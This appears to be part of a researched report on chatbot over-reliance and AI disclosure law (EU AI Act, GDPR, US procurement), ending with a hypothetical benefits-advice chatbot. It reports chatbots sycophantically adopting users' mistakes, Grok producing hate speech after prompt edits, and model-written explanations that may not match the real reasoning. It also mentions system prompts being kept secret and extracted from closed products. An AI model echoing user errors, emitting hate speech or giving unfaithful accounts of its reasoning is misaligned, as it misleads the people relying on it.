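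Lessons can also change what people type. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied people who worked on a ranking problem with a chatbot over several turns. When users included their own mistakes, the mistakes spread into the chatbot's advice, and the users did worse on the task. Teaching people about AI and how to write prompts improved the advice, because the chatbot copied fewer of their incorrect rankings, but it did not stop the mistakes from spreading. In the ibuprofen example, a user who types "I know aspirin is fine with this, so what else is?" may get a worse answer than one who leaves out the assumption. This kind of lesson could help even people who are no better at judging answers.

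Studies that teach students about AI have found mixed effects on reliance itself. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson on AI improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 preprint titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. The two results are compatible, because students can ask better questions and check more often and still believe a convincing wrong answer.

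### Knowing how a chatbot works and knowing when it fails

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching users how AI systems work, what they can do and where their limits lie. Educators often combine these, but a person can learn one without the others, as with Liao and Wortman Vaughan's functional and mechanistic understanding. Understanding next-token prediction gives users good reason to be cautious about every list of drug interactions, but it doesn't help them tell which lists are incomplete. Someone who has never heard of a token may know that chatbots invent references and look up each one before using it.

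Knowing how a system works helps people predict some of its failures. A person who knows that a model's weights stay fixed after training can work out that, without web search, it won't know last night's football score. Such predictions soon become outdated when companies add tools. Among the undergraduates Rismanchian and colleagues tested, those who knew more about language models overestimated them less, although this too is only a correlation.

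Experience using a model can sometimes take the place of technical knowledge. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, interviewed 20 people who had received meaningless replies from ChatGPT 3.5, an older model. Regular users, like people with a computer science background, treated these replies as errors, while novices thought the model was acting on its own. The replies abruptly changed participants' view of ChatGPT from polite and soothing to alien, or to human-like and possibly hostile to people.

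Here a mistaken picture of how the model worked did some harm by frightening people, but Rapp and colleagues' interviews don't show that it led to worse decisions. Both groups could also see that something had gone wrong, as nonsense is the easiest kind of failure to recognise.

Chen and colleagues' follow-up experiment also suggests that people learn from use. Among participants who had watched the companion video, those who had already worked through Theta's flawed answers to eight questions rated language models' cognitive capacities lower (5.41) than those who had not yet seen any (5.83). Using the chatbot had partly reversed the video's effect.

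But experience doesn't always make people more careful. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT predicted increased use the following week better than any kind of completed task did. This may be because the students who point out mistakes are the most committed users. Still, an apology isn't evidence that the next answer will be better, and someone reassured by one has learned little about when the chatbot fails.

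The strongest case for learning what a system does, without learning how it works, comes from research on social media. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) compare this to using a refrigerator, which requires a good idea of what the controls do but no knowledge of thermodynamics. They argue that people can predict an algorithm's behavior, however complex the algorithm, if they are familiar with the concept it uses, can think of that concept as a single idea, and apply it in much the same way as the algorithm does. An algorithm that ranks posts by how political they are could meet all three conditions.

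To test this, the researchers showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the ranking. Participants then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would place higher. They were most accurate when an algorithm met all three conditions, even if it used a language model. When it failed one or more, their accuracy was close to chance, even for some very simple algorithms, such as one that counted certain words. Simplicity was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for people to predict what an algorithm would do.

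These results apply only partly to chatbots. Each algorithm in the experiment did one narrow job, while a chatbot answers questions on nearly any subject and may search the web for some of them. The participants also had to predict a ranking, which they could do without knowing whether the ranking was any good. Similarly, a chatbot user may correctly predict that a question about ibuprofen will produce a list and a warning to consult a doctor, without knowing whether the list is complete.

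The condition that people and the algorithm apply a concept in the same way is especially hard to check with a chatbot. People can judge for themselves whether a post is political, so they can see whether an algorithm agrees with them. But they often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily judge the response. They can still learn from experience how well a chatbot shortens emails, because they can compare the result with the original.

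Whether users can manage without knowing how a chatbot works therefore depends a good deal on whether they can see its failures. A computer science student interviewed by Bouyzourn and Birch trusted ChatGPT to fix faults in his programs because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". He could tell which had happened without knowing how language models work. Someone who takes ibuprofen with the wrong medicine may get no warning before it harms them, and neither practice with chatbots nor a lesson on tokens will help them spot which drug a chatbot's list left out.

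## What should providers of deployed systems have to disclose?

European and American rules already make companies disclose a lot about language models, but mostly to regulators, business customers and government buyers. People who use a chatbot in the EU have a right to know that it is an AI system, and people have a right to an explanation when a computer makes a serious decision about them. Whether companies should have to tell users more depends partly on how many users want to know, who suffers from not knowing, and whether anyone can give a true account.

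### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, from deployers, which use one in their own work. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, while a bank that uses a language model to sort loan applications is a deployer. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed several deadlines, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. The dates below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and from the final text of the amending law, which the Council of the EU (2026) published.

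| Duty | Intended reader | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | The user | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content | Software that detects such content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) |
| Document a general-purpose model | Regulators on request, and companies that build on the model | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
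| Publish a summary of the training content | The public | Same dates as for documentation |
| Explain certain decisions about individuals | The person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

The notice to users contains very little information. Under Article 50, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces, providers can omit it if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with AI. The notice also doesn't correct the most common mistake in the Searchlight poll, since a person can know that a chatbot is AI and still think it looks up exact answers.

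The duty to document covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, regulators can ask how the provider trained and tested a model and how well it did, but must keep trade secrets confidential. Providers must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can do and where it fails. The public gets only the summary of training content, which is much like the one OpenAI publishes under Californian law. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence must still publish the summary, but they do not have to supply the documentation for regulators and companies unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risks. Article 53 does not mention system prompts.

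The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using high-risk AI systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and public benefits. The right applies when a deployer uses the system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the loan example, the applicant would ask the bank, not the company that trained the model.

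The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and without them it is unclear which systems the Article 86 right covers. On the most natural reading, the right will have little effect before then, though a court could disagree.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to an explanation when a computer alone makes a decision about them with legal or similarly significant effects. They are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court of Justice of the EU set out what that information has to contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

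The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract for €10 a month. The company based its refusal on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had arrived at her score, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. This explanation was simple enough to follow, but according to the Austrian court that later heard the case, it suggested that her credit was good, although the assessment had led to the refusal.

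An expert consulted by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the EU held instead that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. However complex the calculation, the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had "actually applied", so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. One acceptable way might be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

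Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the details were a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot rule out access in every case involving a trade secret, as Austria's did.

The ruling requires an explanation to be both usable and true, which is difficult with a language model. Suppose a bank let a model decide on loans and sent applicants the reasons the model wrote. These would be easy to read, but the bank could not guarantee that they described the procedure actually applied. It could do better by running the same application many times, both as submitted and with one fact changed. If the model refused 90 of 100 runs with a monthly income of €1,800 and only 15 of 100 with €2,200, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that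 a higher income would probably have changed the outcome. It would not need to know how the model weighed income. The ruling is about credit scoring and does not settle whether such a test would be enough for a language model.

The GDPR right does not cover an ordinary chatbot answer, because nobody has made a decision about the user. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, since it also applies when a person makes the decision based on an AI system's output. The EU may still change the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), proposed amendments were under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect.

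### The US government as a customer

US federal rules on system prompts apply to government purchases. The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and politically neutral. It lets vendors be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents.

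*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum to agencies from White House budget director Russell Vought, set two levels of disclosure. Agencies must always ask a vendor for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way for users to report biased answers. If an agency thinks it needs more, it may also ask for system prompts, especially any instructions on what the model should do when reliable information is missing or contradictory. Other optional items include what the filters block, bias test results, and features that make a model cite its sources.

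The memorandum's disclosures are meant for the agency that buys the model. It gives members of the public who use the agency's chatbot no right to see the system prompt, although Vought notes that agencies may want more documentation for models that the public will use. Agencies that buy through a reseller may get less information, because the reseller has only what the developer is willing to share. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) made it mandatory policy for its own purchases.

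### What companies publish

AI companies also write different documents for different readers. Model cards and system cards, which typically cover training, risks and test scores, are most useful to people who choose or study models.

Providers vary more in whether they disclose system prompts. *Who Controls the Conversation?* analyzes 1,309 prompts collected in July 2025. The researchers found official prompts from Anthropic and xAI, and Microsoft templates for customers who write their own. But they report that most providers kept their prompts confidential and told their models not to reveal them. A Microsoft workshop recommended that customers' chatbots "respectfully decline" requests for their prompts. The published prompts are in plain language, so anyone can read them, but the companies wrote them to instruct a model rather than to inform a user.

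The same is true of the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and why. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and uses it in training. Other readers can use it to judge whether something Claude does is what the company intended, but they would need tests to learn how often Claude behaves as intended.

### If few users want to know, why disclose more?

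Few users seem likely to read long documents about how a chatbot works. Reddit users rarely complain about not understanding the process, and only 9% of the ordinary users in Smith and colleagues' study put the system prompt among the three most useful features for a health question. Someone might reasonably conclude that the law should require little disclosure, because requiring more would make companies do work that hardly anyone has asked for.

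This is a good argument against showing everyone the information, but a weaker one against publishing it for those who look for it. Suppose a chatbot has N users, a share s of them want a certain document, and each of these gains a benefit worth v from it. If it costs the company F to publish the document, publishing is worthwhile when

N × s × v > F.

Showing the document in every conversation also costs each of the other users some time and attention, c. Leaving aside the company's own costs, this is worthwhile only if

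s × v > (1 − s) × c.

If s is 9%, each interested user has to gain about ten times as much as each uninterested user loses. But if the chatbot has 100 million users, nine million people would benefit from publication, and even a tiny gain for each could justify the cost of a web page. The 9% is only an illustration, since the survey did not measure how many people would read a published prompt.

Demand is also an unreliable guide when people misunderstand the product. Someone who thinks ChatGPT finds exact answers in a database has no reason to ask how often it is wrong, or whether it searched the web this time. Surveys of such people will underestimate how much they would want to know if they understood the process better.

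In the system-prompt study, most people wanted to see the instructions after learning about them, though the survey may have encouraged that answer. The UK citizens' juries are better evidence of what informed people want, and in healthcare they still put accuracy ahead of explanations. So correcting people's misunderstandings would not necessarily make them want every kind of explanation.

When users don't know what to ask, the case for disclosure is strongest for facts that would change their questions. A chatbot could put "Written without a web search" next to an answer, or list the pages it had retrieved. Users could read this in a second, and it would correct the mistaken belief that chatbots look up answers in a database at the moment that belief matters. A long article about training would also correct it, but only for people curious enough to open it.

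### People who have a claim whatever others want

CK's right to an explanation did not depend on how many other people wanted one. The phone company, not CK, used the credit-scoring system, so a survey of the system's users would have asked phone companies and banks what they needed to know. Surveys of users can miss the people a system affects most, which is a serious gap when they are used to decide what companies should disclose.

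*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues that consumers cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they have no insight into why a company made them. The Court of Justice of the EU reasoned similarly that CK needed an explanation to give her point of view and contest the decision. If the purpose of an explanation is to let an individual defend herself, it makes no difference that 99 other people would not have asked for one.

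But this reasoning applies only to decisions that someone can contest, and a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen is not one. A right to have every chatbot answer explained would need some other justification, such as preventing harm, and no company could honour it at present. If the law demanded such explanations anyway, companies would probably supply text the model had written about itself, which might be no more accurate than the information CK first received.

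Some answers fall between these cases because people treat them as decisions, although nobody has formally made one. Someone may give up on an application because a chatbot told them they would not qualify. They may lose as much as CK did, but they have no decision to contest and so no right to an explanation under either European law.

### Letting experts check for everyone

Most people rely on specialists to check lifts and medicines, and they could do the same with chatbots. Ordinary users would then not need to read anything themselves. A few attentive readers might be enough. Suppose that each expert who reads a system prompt has a 5% chance of noticing a harmful instruction. If 50 experts read it independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

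1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Experts tend to look for the same things, so the real chance would be lower. Still, the calculation shows how publishing a document can protect people who don't read it.

xAI's chatbot Grok provides an example. In July 2025 it adopted racist personas and produced hate speech, which the company blamed on unauthorised changes to the system prompt. Because xAI keeps a public record of its prompts, the researchers behind *Who Controls the Conversation?* could follow the edits. On 9 July, the company removed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Three days later it added a similar one, and on 15 July it told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. Publication did not prevent the incident, but it let outsiders check part of the company's account.

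Experts need more than the text of a prompt, however, because an instruction may not have the effect its author intended. *Who Controls the Conversation?* notes that developers rarely report systematic tests of how their prompts change a model's behaviour. To measure an instruction's effect, an auditor has to put the same questions to the system with and without it, and repeat the test when the company edits the prompt or replaces the model. Edits can be substantial, as when Anthropic went within a few months from allowing some sexual or violent creative writing to prohibiting graphic examples of it.

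Regulators can see documents that companies do not publish, which helps when trade secrets or security are at stake. The Omnibus also clarifies how public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination, can get documents through the authorities that supervise AI products. But these arrangements require authorities that are ready to use them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, only a limited number of EU countries had told the Commission whom to contact by mid-2026, although they were due to appoint the authorities by August 2025. Because much of the documentation is confidential, users also cannot tell whether anyone has read it.

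What experts look for also depends on who employs them. A US agency that follows Vought's memorandum will examine a model for political bias and truthfulness, but may never test whether claimants or patients understand the model's answers. Technical training doesn't guarantee that experts will find faults, as Weber's study showed. Delegation works best when several groups with different interests have access, such as regulators, academics, journalists and organisations that represent the people affected.

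Even a good audit can't show whether a particular answer is right. If an auditor finds that a chatbot answers 95% of questions about drug interactions correctly, that can help a user decide whether to ask it which drugs interact with ibuprofen. But the user still needs a source to check the answer against.

### What more disclosure would cost

Long documents can bury the few facts a user needs. The nine Anthropic prompts in the 2025 collection averaged 11,714 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, which would take about eight minutes to read. Most people would not do this before asking about a painkiller. The Court of Justice of the EU recognised the same problem when it ruled that a full description of an automated decision would not count as a proper explanation. This is a reason to present information in layers, but it doesn't justify withholding the full text. Providers could put a line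 next to the answer and a short summary one click away, and keep the full text available for specialists.

A more serious objection is that disclosure could falsely reassure users. If the law required chatbots to explain every answer, a company could comply by having its model write a convincing paragraph, and users might then accept more wrong answers, as participants did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The objection is weaker for information that helps people check an answer or gives them a reason to doubt it, such as sources and measured error rates.

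Partial disclosure can also mislead. Someone who reads Anthropic's published core prompt, for example, may not realise that other versions exist for web search. A company that publishes part of a prompt should therefore state what it left out.

Companies usually keep system prompts secret for security, since knowing a safeguard's exact wording may make it easier to get around. But secrecy has been rather ineffective. *Who Controls the Conversation?* collected 170 prompts for general-purpose products from public collections maintained by enthusiasts, compared with 32 from official sources. Many of the 170 were extracted from closed products, while others belonged to open-source software. Attackers know where to find these collections, while most ordinary users do not. Leaked copies can be incomplete or out of date, so keeping a prompt secret may still slow an attacker down. A company could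 withhold only the few passages where secrecy matters for security, give them to a regulator and say publicly that it has done so, much as the court required Dun & Bradstreet to do with its trade secrets.

The financial cost depends on what the company has to disclose. Publishing a system prompt costs little because the company has already written it. Measuring error rates for many kinds of question is expensive, and the company has to repeat the work after each major change. Firms that build a chatbot on another company's model may not have the information unless that company supplies it. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, and the Council of the EU text cites late technical standards, missing national authorities and the risk of significantly higher costs. These are good reasons to give companies time and to ask less of small ones, but they apply mainly to testing and documentation,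 and hardly at all to telling users whether the chatbot has searched the web.

### Matching the information to the reader

The arguments for and against disclosure apply differently to the five kinds of knowledge a user might want.

| Kind of knowledge | Who wants it | Does showing it help? | Who could supply it truthfully? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How such systems work in general | Most US adults think people should understand what AI is, and builders give understanding a higher priority than ordinary users do | A little: a short lesson made people warier of contradictions but not clearly better at spotting wrong answers | Providers, teachers and independent experts |
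| Why the chatbot gave this answer | Many users like explanations, and people affected by a decision may need one to contest it | Explanations written by a model can make wrong answers more convincing | For a language model, nobody can do so fully; a deployer can report how changing the facts changes the result |
| Where the information came from | Ordinary users, who chose it most often for a health question | Yes, modestly, and mostly when people open the source | The company running the chatbot, for pages it retrieves; the model's developer, only in general terms, for training data |
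| What instructions the company gave | Few users when they have to choose, but most when asked about it alone; also researchers and journalists | It lets outsiders check the company, but there is little evidence on whether it improves users' judgment | Each company, for the instructions it wrote |
| How likely the answer is to be wrong | Most users, for questions about health, law and money | It could, but users disagree about what "confidence" means | Independent testers, or a company that publishes its test method and results |

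Many people want the second row, an explanation of how the model reached its answer, but nobody can yet supply it, so requiring one for every answer would be a mistake. A better rule would stop companies from presenting a model's justification as that explanation, while still letting them offer it as an argument that users can check. There is a good case for requiring companies to show sources and error rates where people will see them, at least when a mistake could do serious harm. Companies should also publish their system prompts, with dated changes, but need not show them to every user.

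### A chatbot that advises on welfare benefits

A hypothetical benefits agency in the EU runs a chatbot for the public. A woman who works 20 hours a week and looks after her disabled father asks whether she can get help with her rent. The chatbot replies that she earns too much. But the rules make an exception for carers, and she qualifies.

The AI Act treats systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services* says this is because such systems can significantly affect people's livelihoods and rights. But the Commission does not count a system as high-risk under this heading if it uses anonymised data to match people with suitable services and pre-fill applications for them. The agency's chatbot is hard to classify because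 the agency may have meant it only to inform people, yet it has just told someone that she is not eligible.

The difference matters because she may now decide not to apply. *Recital 58*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, says benefit claimants typically depend on the payments and are in a vulnerable position towards the authorities. If she doesn't apply, the agency never makes a decision about her, so she has no right to an explanation. If she applies and a computer alone rejects her, she can ask for an explanation under the GDPR. If an official rejects her on the basis of a high-risk system's output, she may be entitled to one under Article 86 of the Act. But public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the Act for high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect.

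Judging by the table, the agency needs to tell her only a few general facts before any of this happens. It could say above the box where she types that a language model writes the answers from the agency's published rules, and that the model can make mistakes and cannot see her file. The notice that the AI Act requires would tell her only that she is dealing with AI.

If she asks why she earns too much, the agency should not rely on the language model's own explanation. It could let the model handle the conversation and have a separate program apply the benefit rules, as in the laptop recommender that Schott and colleagues tested. The program could show exactly which facts it had used: 20 hours of work, her wages, her rent and no caring duties. The last item would reveal the mistake. The agency would have to test the display with claimants, because even an accurate one can confuse people.

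The answer should also quote the rule it relies on, with its date and a link. Many people don't open links, so the important sentence has to appear in the answer itself. But sources help less with omissions than with invented rules, because a correct quotation about the income limit would not show that the chatbot had left out the exception for carers.

The chatbot's instructions matter more in this case than they do for ibuprofen, because the agency's interests may differ from hers. The agency may want shorter conversations, fewer phone calls or lower spending. An instruction to keep answers brief could make the chatbot leave out the exception, even if nobody intended that. Few claimants would read the system prompt, but charities and lawyers who advise them would, and they would know which omissions to look for. The agency can publish only its own instructions. The company that supplies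 the model may have added others that take precedence, so the contract should require the company to disclose them. US agencies can already ask vendors for this under Vought's memorandum.

To tell her how likely the answer is to be wrong, the agency needs results for people in her situation. Suppose specialists check the chatbot's answers to 1,000 test questions. It gets 98% of the 900 questions about common situations right, but only 70% of the 100 about carers. Its overall accuracy is then

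(0.98 × 900 + 0.70 × 100) / 1,000 ≈ 95%.

If the agency publishes only this figure, it will reassure the people who have most reason to worry. The 70% also comes from only 100 questions, which makes it uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. The agency should therefore test more of the situations in which the chatbot does badly. It should also report separately how often the chatbot wrongly tells people they don't qualify, because these errors may never be discovered if those people don't apply.

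Whenever the chatbot gives her a negative answer, it should also tell her that she can still apply and how to reach a member of staff. The AI Act requires the agency to support its staff's understanding of AI, although since the Omnibus it does not have to guarantee any particular level. The person who takes her call should at least know that the chatbot's answer is not a decision. If she applies, the agency has to make a decision, which she can challenge.
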